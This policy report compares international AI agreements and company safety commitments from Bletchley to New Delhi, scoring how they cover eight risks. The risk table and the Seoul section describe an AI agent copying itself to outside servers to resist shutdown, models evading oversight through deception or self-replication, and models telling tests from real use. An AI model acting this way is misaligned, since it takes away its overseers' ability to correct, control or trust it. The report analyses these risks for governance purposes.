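# Which risks international AI agreements cover, from election interference to loss of control

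## What an international AI instrument is and what it means to cover a risk

An international AI instrument is a text about artificial intelligence agreed across borders by states, companies or both. A few of these texts are legally binding, and the rest are voluntary. Governments signed the best-known early example, a declaration on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Since then, states have produced more summit declarations, a Council of Europe treaty, United Nations General Assembly resolutions and statements on military AI. Technology companies have signed an accord on deceptive election material and several sets of safety commitments.

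Some of the texts concern familiar harms, such as faked recordings of politicians or software that unfairly turns down loan applicants, while others concern AI systems that might escape human control. People disagree about whether attention to runaway AI takes attention away from faked recordings, and this is hard to settle without first agreeing on what it means for a text to cover a risk.

### Kinds of instrument

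A text's title does not normally determine its legal force, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. A text is a treaty if states or international organisations concluded it in writing, under international law, and meant it to create legal rights and duties. Conventions, charters, protocols and agreements can all be treaties.

Declarations are usually not legally binding. States often choose the word because they want to announce aims without taking on legal duties, as they did in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong. The AI summit declarations are non-binding, like the Rio Declaration.

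Only states and international organisations can make treaties, so when a company promises at a summit to test its models before release, it makes a voluntary commitment, however firm the wording. The commitment itself sets no consequences for breaking it, but national law may. A regulator might, for instance, treat the broken promise as misleading customers.

A code of practice or code of conduct is more detailed and sets out steps for developers, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Codes are voluntary too, though a law can give them legal weight. For example, a company can follow the European Union's code for general-purpose models to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The code that the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on in 2023 is not tied to any statute.

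States adopt UN resolutions in UN bodies such as the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly makes recommendations to states, as the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* explains. Most resolutions pass without a vote, after informal talks have produced wording that everyone can accept. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* entry, the vague language that wins consensus is often the reason a resolution creates no duties, while a precise recommendation can have an impact even without legal force. A comparison therefore has to record a text's precision separately from its legal status.

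### How a treaty takes effect

Treaties take effect in stages, which people who report on them often confuse. According to the glossary of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, a state that signs a treaty expresses its interest in the treaty and its intention to join. Signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty, but the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

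A state that signs a treaty becomes bound by it when it ratifies. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty needs. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Some treaties also let a state enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions for that state alone.

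Even a ratified treaty has no force until enough others have ratified it. The treaty itself normally sets the number, and once it enters into force it binds only those that have consented. (Some treaties, mostly routine ones between two states, skip ratification and bind on signature.)

States began signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 30). It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If the last required ratification came on 10 January, the three months would end on 10 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

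On 23 October 2026, the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights had 21 signatures and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl). The European Union had ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention still needed four more ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification did not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state. Given the waiting period, the convention could not enter into force before February 2027. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had signed it but were not bound by it.

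As of October, the convention was not in force for anyone. The Council of Europe's overview describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which is accurate about the type of text. But the overview also lists the EU under "Parties", a word the organisation's own glossary reserves for those for which a treaty is already in force.

### Eight risks

The closest thing to an official list of AI risks is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominated the more than 100 independent experts who guided the work. The safety report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with chapters on manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and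 chemical dangers, loss of control and the labour market, among others. It has no separate chapter on discrimination, environmental harm or military use, but governments have written about all three, so a comparison of instruments needs a wider list. The examples in the table are illustrations, not reports of particular events.

| Risk | An example |
| --- | --- |
| Election interference and disinformation | A cloned recording of a candidate's voice tells supporters that polling day has moved |
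| Discrimination and other rights harms | A hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group |
| Job loss and concentrated economic power | A firm replaces its call centre with AI that only two or three companies can supply |
| Environmental harm | A new data centre draws down the water supply of a dry region |
| Cyber misuse | A criminal gang uses a model to find a hole in a hospital's software and write the code to exploit it |
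| CBRN misuse (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials) | A model helps a small group past the step at which its attempt to grow a pathogen kept failing |
| Misalignment and loss of control | An AI agent copies itself to outside servers and keeps working after its developer tries to shut it down |
| Military use | A targeting system picks out a building from old data and an officer approves the strike in seconds |

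Misuse and misalignment are easy to confuse. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Misalignment means that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The outcome people fear most from misalignment is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight in a way that nobody can readily stop or reverse.

"Systemic risk" has two meanings. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it covers effects on society as a whole, such as changes in the labour market. In EU law, it means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. A reader who finds the phrase in two instruments could wrongly assume that they cover the same risks.

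### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

People often sort AI risks into near-term and long-term ones. The labels sound as if they were about dates. But Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers were using them to answer four different questions at once:

- Capabilities: does the harm come from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the consequences fall on society now or much further in the future?
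- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem, and how speculative is it?
- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

Each question has a range of answers, and the answer to one does not determine the answer to another. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote one guide to AI policy that defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is far more advanced. Because the first definition depends on the date and the second on the technology, an issue that is already a problem and that better AI would make far worse fits both.

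This confusion has led people to argue about different questions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on their arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the underlying disagreement as being about how important and tractable it is to work on the danger in advance.

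A two-way split also hides whole classes of problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that biased software could entrench inequalities that are then very hard to undo, and that products that rely on large amounts of data could change people's expectations of privacy. These problems fit neither label because they come from current technology but their consequences might last for generations.

Their paper is about how researchers choose topics rather than what governments sign, and it predates every summit text, but its four questions still apply well enough. For comparing instruments, it helps to label risks by just one of them, capability. A near-term risk is harm that AI already does or could do with today's systems. A long-term risk is harm that people expect mainly from systems more capable than those in use when the text was written, above all loss of control. A long-term risk need not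 be decades away, and a risk's label can change as AI systems improve, even if the wording that describes it stays the same.

Between the 2023 Bletchley declaration and early 2026, AI-assisted cyberattacks went from a largely anticipated risk to a current one. In the declaration, governments listed cybersecurity among their special concerns about frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI helping with several steps of an attack, including finding targets and weaknesses and writing malicious code, according to the news site TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a government summary, includes cyberattacks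 among the real-world harms for which evidence is growing.

The answers to Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions had changed. The necessary capability existed, the harm had begun, and people understood it much better, though how bad it could get remained open. The report's experts still judged in February 2026 that AI could not reliably carry out a long attack without human help, but they were judging the models of the time, and stronger ones followed within months. So a clause on cyber misuse that addressed a future risk when governments signed it in 2023 addresses a present harm when it appears in a text from late 2026. Anyone measuring how much attention "long-term" risks receive has to check the date of each text first.

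### A scale for coverage

Two texts can both mention election interference but differ greatly in what they require. To measure such differences, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies from 0 to 3 on each of 29 types of risk; the average was 0.64. This report applies the same scale to the eight risks above, but with a slightly stricter standard for a 3, which requires that someone be able both to check compliance and to penalise a failure.

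An invented clause on elections, written four ways, shows the steps.

| Score | Wording of the clause | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, silent | "The signatories will help election offices use AI to serve voters." | Elections appear, but no danger to them does |
| 1, named | "The signatories are concerned that AI-made recordings may deceive voters." | The danger appears, with nothing to do about it |
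| 2, provided for | "Each signatory will require AI companies to label artificial recordings of candidates." | There is a definite step to take |
| 3, enforceable | "Each signatory will require AI companies to label artificial recordings of candidates. An independent authority will inspect the companies and fine those that fail to do so." | Someone can check, and can punish a failure |

Most of the hard scoring decisions are between 1 and 2. A pledge to "work towards trustworthy elections" scores 1 because it states a goal but no specific step towards it. A pledge to adopt labelling rules scores 2, even if each country may choose its own method. A clause that provides for an inspector with no power to penalise anyone still scores only 2.

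Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), from MIT and elsewhere, independently drew a similar line in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They graded 684 American federal documents on a three-level scale: no mention, a brief mention without specific measures, and measures with clear procedures. They counted a risk only where a document dealt with the risk itself, which is why the first clause in the table gets a 0 even though it is about elections. An AI model did the grading. The underlying project had earlier compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents, so individual grades deserve some caution.

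Hung and colleagues also warn that a long, detailed passage on a risk does not guarantee effective governance, and that a missing one does not prove a gap, because general laws may already apply. Existing treaties may apply too. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons whether or not their makers used AI, so leaving them out of an AI declaration does not make them legal. Averages can also mislead because they count the move from silence to a mention the same as the move from a definite duty to a fine, which few people who have to comply with a rule would see as equivalent.

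A score on this scale depends only on the instrument's wording, not on speeches at the signing or guesses about what the signers meant. A concern that appears only in a preamble, the opening part of a treaty that gives its motives and sets no duties, scores 1 at most.

The other rule is to report whether the text is in force and who has signed it separately from the score. Including legal status in the score would hide the difference between a strong treaty that nobody has ratified and a weak declaration that every major AI power supports. For the Council of Europe convention, the separate entry would show that on 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatures and one ratification and was not in force.

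## The Bletchley and Seoul summit texts, 2023–2024

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people came, including ministers, company leaders and academics. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired a second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The two meetings produced several texts, none of them legally binding: a declaration that both the United States and China supported, two further statements by governments, a set of promises by AI companies, and the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

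### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which has one paragraph on everyday harms and another on frontier risks. The everyday harms come from AI already used in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. The signatories recognise that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy need attention, and they note that AI can generate deceptive content. They call these issues "critically important" and urgent, but respond only by welcoming the work of other international bodies.

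The Bletchley Declaration says that substantial risks from frontier models may come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is diplomatic language for misalignment and the loss of control that could follow from it. The declaration expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the chance that frontier models will make disinformation worse. It says the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

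The plan of work that follows applies only to frontier risks. The signatories agree to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to support an international research network. Each government is to develop its own policies, including tools for testing models and public bodies with the skills to use them. Developers should be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

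| Risk | What the signatories agreed to do about it |
| --- | --- |
| Bias, unfairness and loss of privacy | Welcome work under way elsewhere |
| Deceptive content in general | Nothing specific |
| Disinformation that frontier models make worse | Research and testing, within the general work on frontier risks |
| Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Research, testing and national policies, with openness from developers |
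| Misalignment and loss of control | The same |
| Job loss, concentrated economic power, environmental harm, military use | Nothing; the text omits them |

The Bletchley Declaration mentions employment only as a field where AI is already in use, and it lists climate and biodiversity as fields where AI could help. It does not mention elections.

Even the frontier plan is loose. Its only date is 2024, when the countries hoped to meet again, and each country may adapt its policies to "national circumstances". This probably made the text easier to sign. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed it: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and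 the United States. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

On the summit's second day, ten of the 28 countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made a more specific deal, which the UK government recorded in *Safety Testing* (2023). They agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, both before and after release, for capabilities that threatened national security, public safety or society. The United States took part, but China did not.

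### The complaint about present harms

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. They worried about false stories that could damage people's reputations and threaten elections, about criminal use of AI, and about systems that deepen inequality and discrimination. Some suggested that these problems might be an urgent threat to democracy.

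The organisers replied that the two kinds of work could continue side by side. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had made the same point in a speech a week earlier. They also pointed to the Council of Europe, which was negotiating its AI treaty, and the G7, which had begun projects on disinformation and election integrity. Military use was "not the main subject of discussion", but the UK and others welcomed a separate summit on it that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted.

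This is the host's own account of the criticism, so it may well be milder than what people said. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the other forums doing their part. It is also slightly at odds with the organisers' press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), which gives the risks beyond frontier AI one short sentence, mentioning bias and privacy.

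Several attendees at Bletchley raised the prospect of AI interfering with elections in the near future, and the chair listed it as a subject for later sessions. Six months later, neither of the two government statements from Seoul mentioned elections or disinformation.

### The International AI Safety Report

The plan for shared science had a more lasting result: an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government announced the participating countries' support for it at Bletchley in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the work, with advice from a panel of experts from those countries. An interim version was ready for Seoul. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

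The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which include effects on people's ability to make their own choices. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, with ordinary errors such as invented facts or faulty code, because in both cases the system does harm that nobody intended. According to the report, which used evidence available up to December 2025, current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

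The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, citing the Bletchley Declaration's concern with them, and left the broader problems to others, including a new United Nations scientific panel. The absence of a chapter on bias therefore reflects a decision about scope, not a finding that bias matters less. The organisers had defended the same division of labour in 2023.

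Political support changed as well. The 2026 edition's list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States.

### What governments agreed in Seoul

At Seoul, leaders issued a declaration on 21 May and ministers issued a longer statement the next day. The Australian government republished both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

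The leaders represented the EU and the same ten countries that had joined the Bletchley testing deal: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their declaration, they treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and wrote about risk only in general terms, without mentioning cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. They committed to human rights and to environmentally sustainable technology but set out no specific steps. In an annex, they said they intended to cooperate on safety science, for instance by sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and designing tests together.

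The ministers were much more precise. They recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped "non-state actors" make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. They saw another severe risk in a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", which it might do by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" (copying and changing itself) without explicit human approval.

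The phrase "capability or propensity" covers two things that are tested differently. To test capability, an evaluator might tell a model to copy itself to another server and see whether it can. To test propensity, the evaluator would give the model some other task and see whether it copies itself anyway. The ministers counted either as a possible source of severe risk, and they acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment". At Bletchley, governments had only mentioned "issues of control".

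Governments also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The statement's wording is noncommittal, however. Ministers "recognize", "plan" and have an "ambition", and no government has to apply a threshold once it exists.

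The Seoul ministerial statement omits cyberattacks, one of the special concerns at Bletchley, but adds environmental harm. The ministers encouraged developers to consider their energy and resource use and recommended low-power chips and environmentally friendly data centres.

Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the Seoul ministerial statement. They included Mexico and New Zealand, which had not supported the Bletchley Declaration, but not Brazil, China or Ireland, which had. The most detailed wording on loss of control from either summit therefore lacks China's support. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China did not rule out taking part in future and signed the next summit's text in Paris.

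### How the companies' commitments work

Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now known as Z.ai, was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. The others included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung and xAI, according to the UK government. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 20.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks, before the summit in France in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The procedure works like this:

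1. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it took measures to reduce it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
3. It describes the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting it from theft.
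4. It checks whether the model has crossed a threshold or is getting close. If the model has crossed one, the company continues only if it judges that its measures will bring the remaining risk back below the threshold.
5. If no measures can do that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a beginner serious help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Its testers find that a new model does this, so the company adds filters and tests again. It can release the model if the filters work, but must hold it back if the testers keep getting past them and nothing else works.

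Each company largely judges itself at every stage. It chooses the thresholds and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although it should take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. The companies promised to be open about how they do this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

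The commitments also do not specify which risks are severe. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so a company could comply fully and still leave one of these out of its framework. Developers have often set thresholds for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy risks, according to participants quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about discussions at the Paris summit.

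### Whether the companies complied

It is easiest to check whether a company published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the promises of the original 16 companies, reported just after the deadline that most had not fully kept them. It named Meta, Mistral and xAI among those that fell short.

Some signatories published their frameworks late. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, which evaluates AI models, includes published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Six of the others had published nothing that met the promise: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise,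 including all three Chinese ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviewed nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that five of the seven signatories, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, had published frameworks by mid-2026, while Mistral and Z.ai had not. The other two companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had never signed the commitments.

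Publishing a framework is a low standard to meet. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are not surprising in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company could score 54% by copying its peers' best practice on every criterion, so companies could do much better without inventing anything new.

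Two of their findings are directly relevant to the Seoul promise. First, companies' plans for dealing with loss of control were especially thin and often only described open research problems. Second, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a company broke its promise.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warned that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi-based AI company G42 had by then promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model could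 stay under a threshold in testing and cross it after release.

The most serious finding, from the Future of Life Institute, is that by June 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, though the Seoul commitments contain no exception for competition. The companies could point out that the text lets their approaches evolve if they explain the change. But if that clause covers the promise not to build or release a model whose risks are intolerable, a company can drop the promise whenever it chooses, as long as it explains why.

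California's law SB 53 has since added some outside enforcement. Stelling and colleagues note that it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

### Scores on the eight risks

| Risk | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul leaders' declaration | Seoul ministerial statement | Companies' commitments |
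| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election interference and disinformation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Discrimination and other rights harms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Job loss and concentrated economic power | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental harm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CBRN misuse | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Military use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
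| *Signatories* | *29 countries and the EU* | *10 countries and the EU* | *27 countries and the EU* | *20 companies* |

Nothing scores 3, because none of the texts gives anyone the power to penalise a signatory. California's fines do not count because they come from a different law.

The companies' commitments contain the most detailed procedure of the four texts, but they score 0 for the risks they do not name because only the wording counts. If scored by their evident purpose, they would get a 2 for cyber misuse, CBRN misuse and loss of control. Their only 2 is for disinformation, because the companies also agreed to give users a way to tell whether audio or video is AI-generated.

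The Bletchley Declaration's score for disinformation is a close call. Its research and testing plan covers disinformation only where frontier models make it worse, and faking a candidate's voice does not require a frontier model. A more generous scorer could give it a 2. The ministerial statement's 2 for environmental harm is generous, since the ministers only encouraged companies to act, but low-power chips are a concrete step. The ministers also wanted to retrain workers to use AI confidently, which scores 0 because they did not mention possible job losses.

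## The Paris and New Delhi summit texts, 2025–2026

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The organisers had dropped "safety" from the title, and the texts changed too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a series that first focused on the existential risks of frontier AI and had shifted to its real-world impact by the New Delhi summit. Each summit produced a non-binding statement with many more signatories than the Bletchley Declaration.

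### What the Paris statement covers

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris text, which is called the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It deals mainly with who benefits from AI and what AI costs society:

- **Access.** The signatories want to narrow digital divides, the gaps between people and countries that have technology and those that lack it. A group of founding members launched a platform to support shared data, models and computing power for projects in the public interest.
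- **Jobs.** They recognise a need to know more about AI's effects on the job market and propose a network of observatories to study them.
- **Market concentration.** They want to help innovation thrive while "avoiding market concentration", but they do not explain how.
- **Energy.** They discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory to track it with the International Energy Agency.
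- **Information integrity.** They promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". This presumably includes disinformation, though the text does not mention elections.

The word "risks" appears only in that last promise. Cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control, which were special concerns in 2023, are all missing. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, without saying what those commitments were about.

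This was a thin response to work that was due in Paris. The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready by then, and the Paris statement does not mention thresholds. The companies' safety frameworks were due too, but none of the companies presented one at the event, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank. Outside groups hastily arranged sessions on the frameworks in hotels around the city, as the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

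The version of the summit statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has a note limiting it to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits. But Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, complained in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that military AI was prominent across the summit's agenda.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

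The Canadian government lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61. Six countries that backed the Bletchley Declaration are not on the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The British government told reporters that it agreed with much of the text. It objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government would disagree with. He is right about what the statement contains,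 but the government's stated complaint was about omissions, and the text does omit the security risks that Britain had put at the centre of its own summit.

The American reasons are less certain. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, NPR). He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. CSIS cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

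According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Times* reported during the Paris summit that the United States had insisted on a text with no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final statement mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. The aims of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, explain the absence of frontier risks more simply than American pressure does. He wanted a summit about optimism and investment, and he announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI around the time of the summit. A draft that had leaked by the first morning already made only a passing reference to Bletchley's aims.

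Britain wanted more on security, while the United States apparently wanted less on inclusion and the environment. Neither country signed, but that is little evidence of whether either government thought frontier risks mattered.

### The safety institutes change their names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, at the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The American government later renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes. The international network that links such institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

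The new names are better evidence of what governments wanted to advertise than of what the institutes do. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon fits under "security" as well as it did under "safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Brookings reports that the renamed American centre still convenes the international network. Vance had also mocked the word "safety" in Paris, which gave officials a reason to avoid it whatever work they meant to continue.

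### The New Delhi Declaration

The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called chakras. Each comes with at least one voluntary initiative.

| Pillar | What the signatories want | Initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to what countries need to build and use AI | A charter on spreading access |
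| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, including of open-source AI | A collection of successful uses for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Secure, trustworthy and robust systems | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | More research infrastructure and joint projects | A network of scientific institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI that helps people get information and services | A platform for exchanging lessons |
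| Human capital | AI skills for workers, officials and the public | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy and costs less | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

The signatories "take note of" most of these initiatives and "recognize" the rest, but do not promise to carry out any of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text, and "risk" and "safety" never appear.

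Misuse, disinformation and loss of control would most likely fall under the pillar on secure and trusted AI. Its strongest statement about danger is that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The signatories also endorse security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". "Security aspects" could mean hackers stealing a model, criminals using one to attack a hospital, or operators losing control of one. The text doesn't define the term, so a government could sign it while believing in any of these dangers or none.

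Press coverage made the declaration sound more specific than it is. The AFP report *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) describes a cautious tone on safety risks "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens, but the official text mentions none of these three dangers. It does recognise AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. It also recommends training people for an AI-driven economy but does not mention possible job losses.

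India's government delayed publishing the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's undated list has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Brookings apparently used the same total on 12 March, when it wrote that the United States had joined 91 others.

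The New Delhi text's supporters include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran, a wider range than any earlier summit text had. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that getting so many parties to agree was bound to make the pillars broad and generic.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said at the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. The declaration also contains nothing on human rights, gender equality or the United Nations, all of which are in the Paris statement, and this probably made it easier for the United States to sign.

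### The companies' two commitments in New Delhi

On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary commitments by AI companies. *The Big Picture*, a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that made them, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

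In one commitment, companies agreed to study how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A company might report, for instance, what share of its traffic comes from people preparing accounts or writing software, without revealing who they were or what they asked. Vaishnaw, quoted in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), said the purpose is to support "evidence-based policymaking on jobs, skills, and economic transformation". A labour ministry could use such figures to see which occupations are changing first, but it would depend on what each company chose to measure.

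The other commitment is to strengthen tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultural settings, especially in developing countries. A developer might check whether a model that gives sound medical advice in English also does so in Tamil. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first commitment of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it. Such tests may also have some value for safety, since a company that tests only in English learns little about how its model behaves in other languages.

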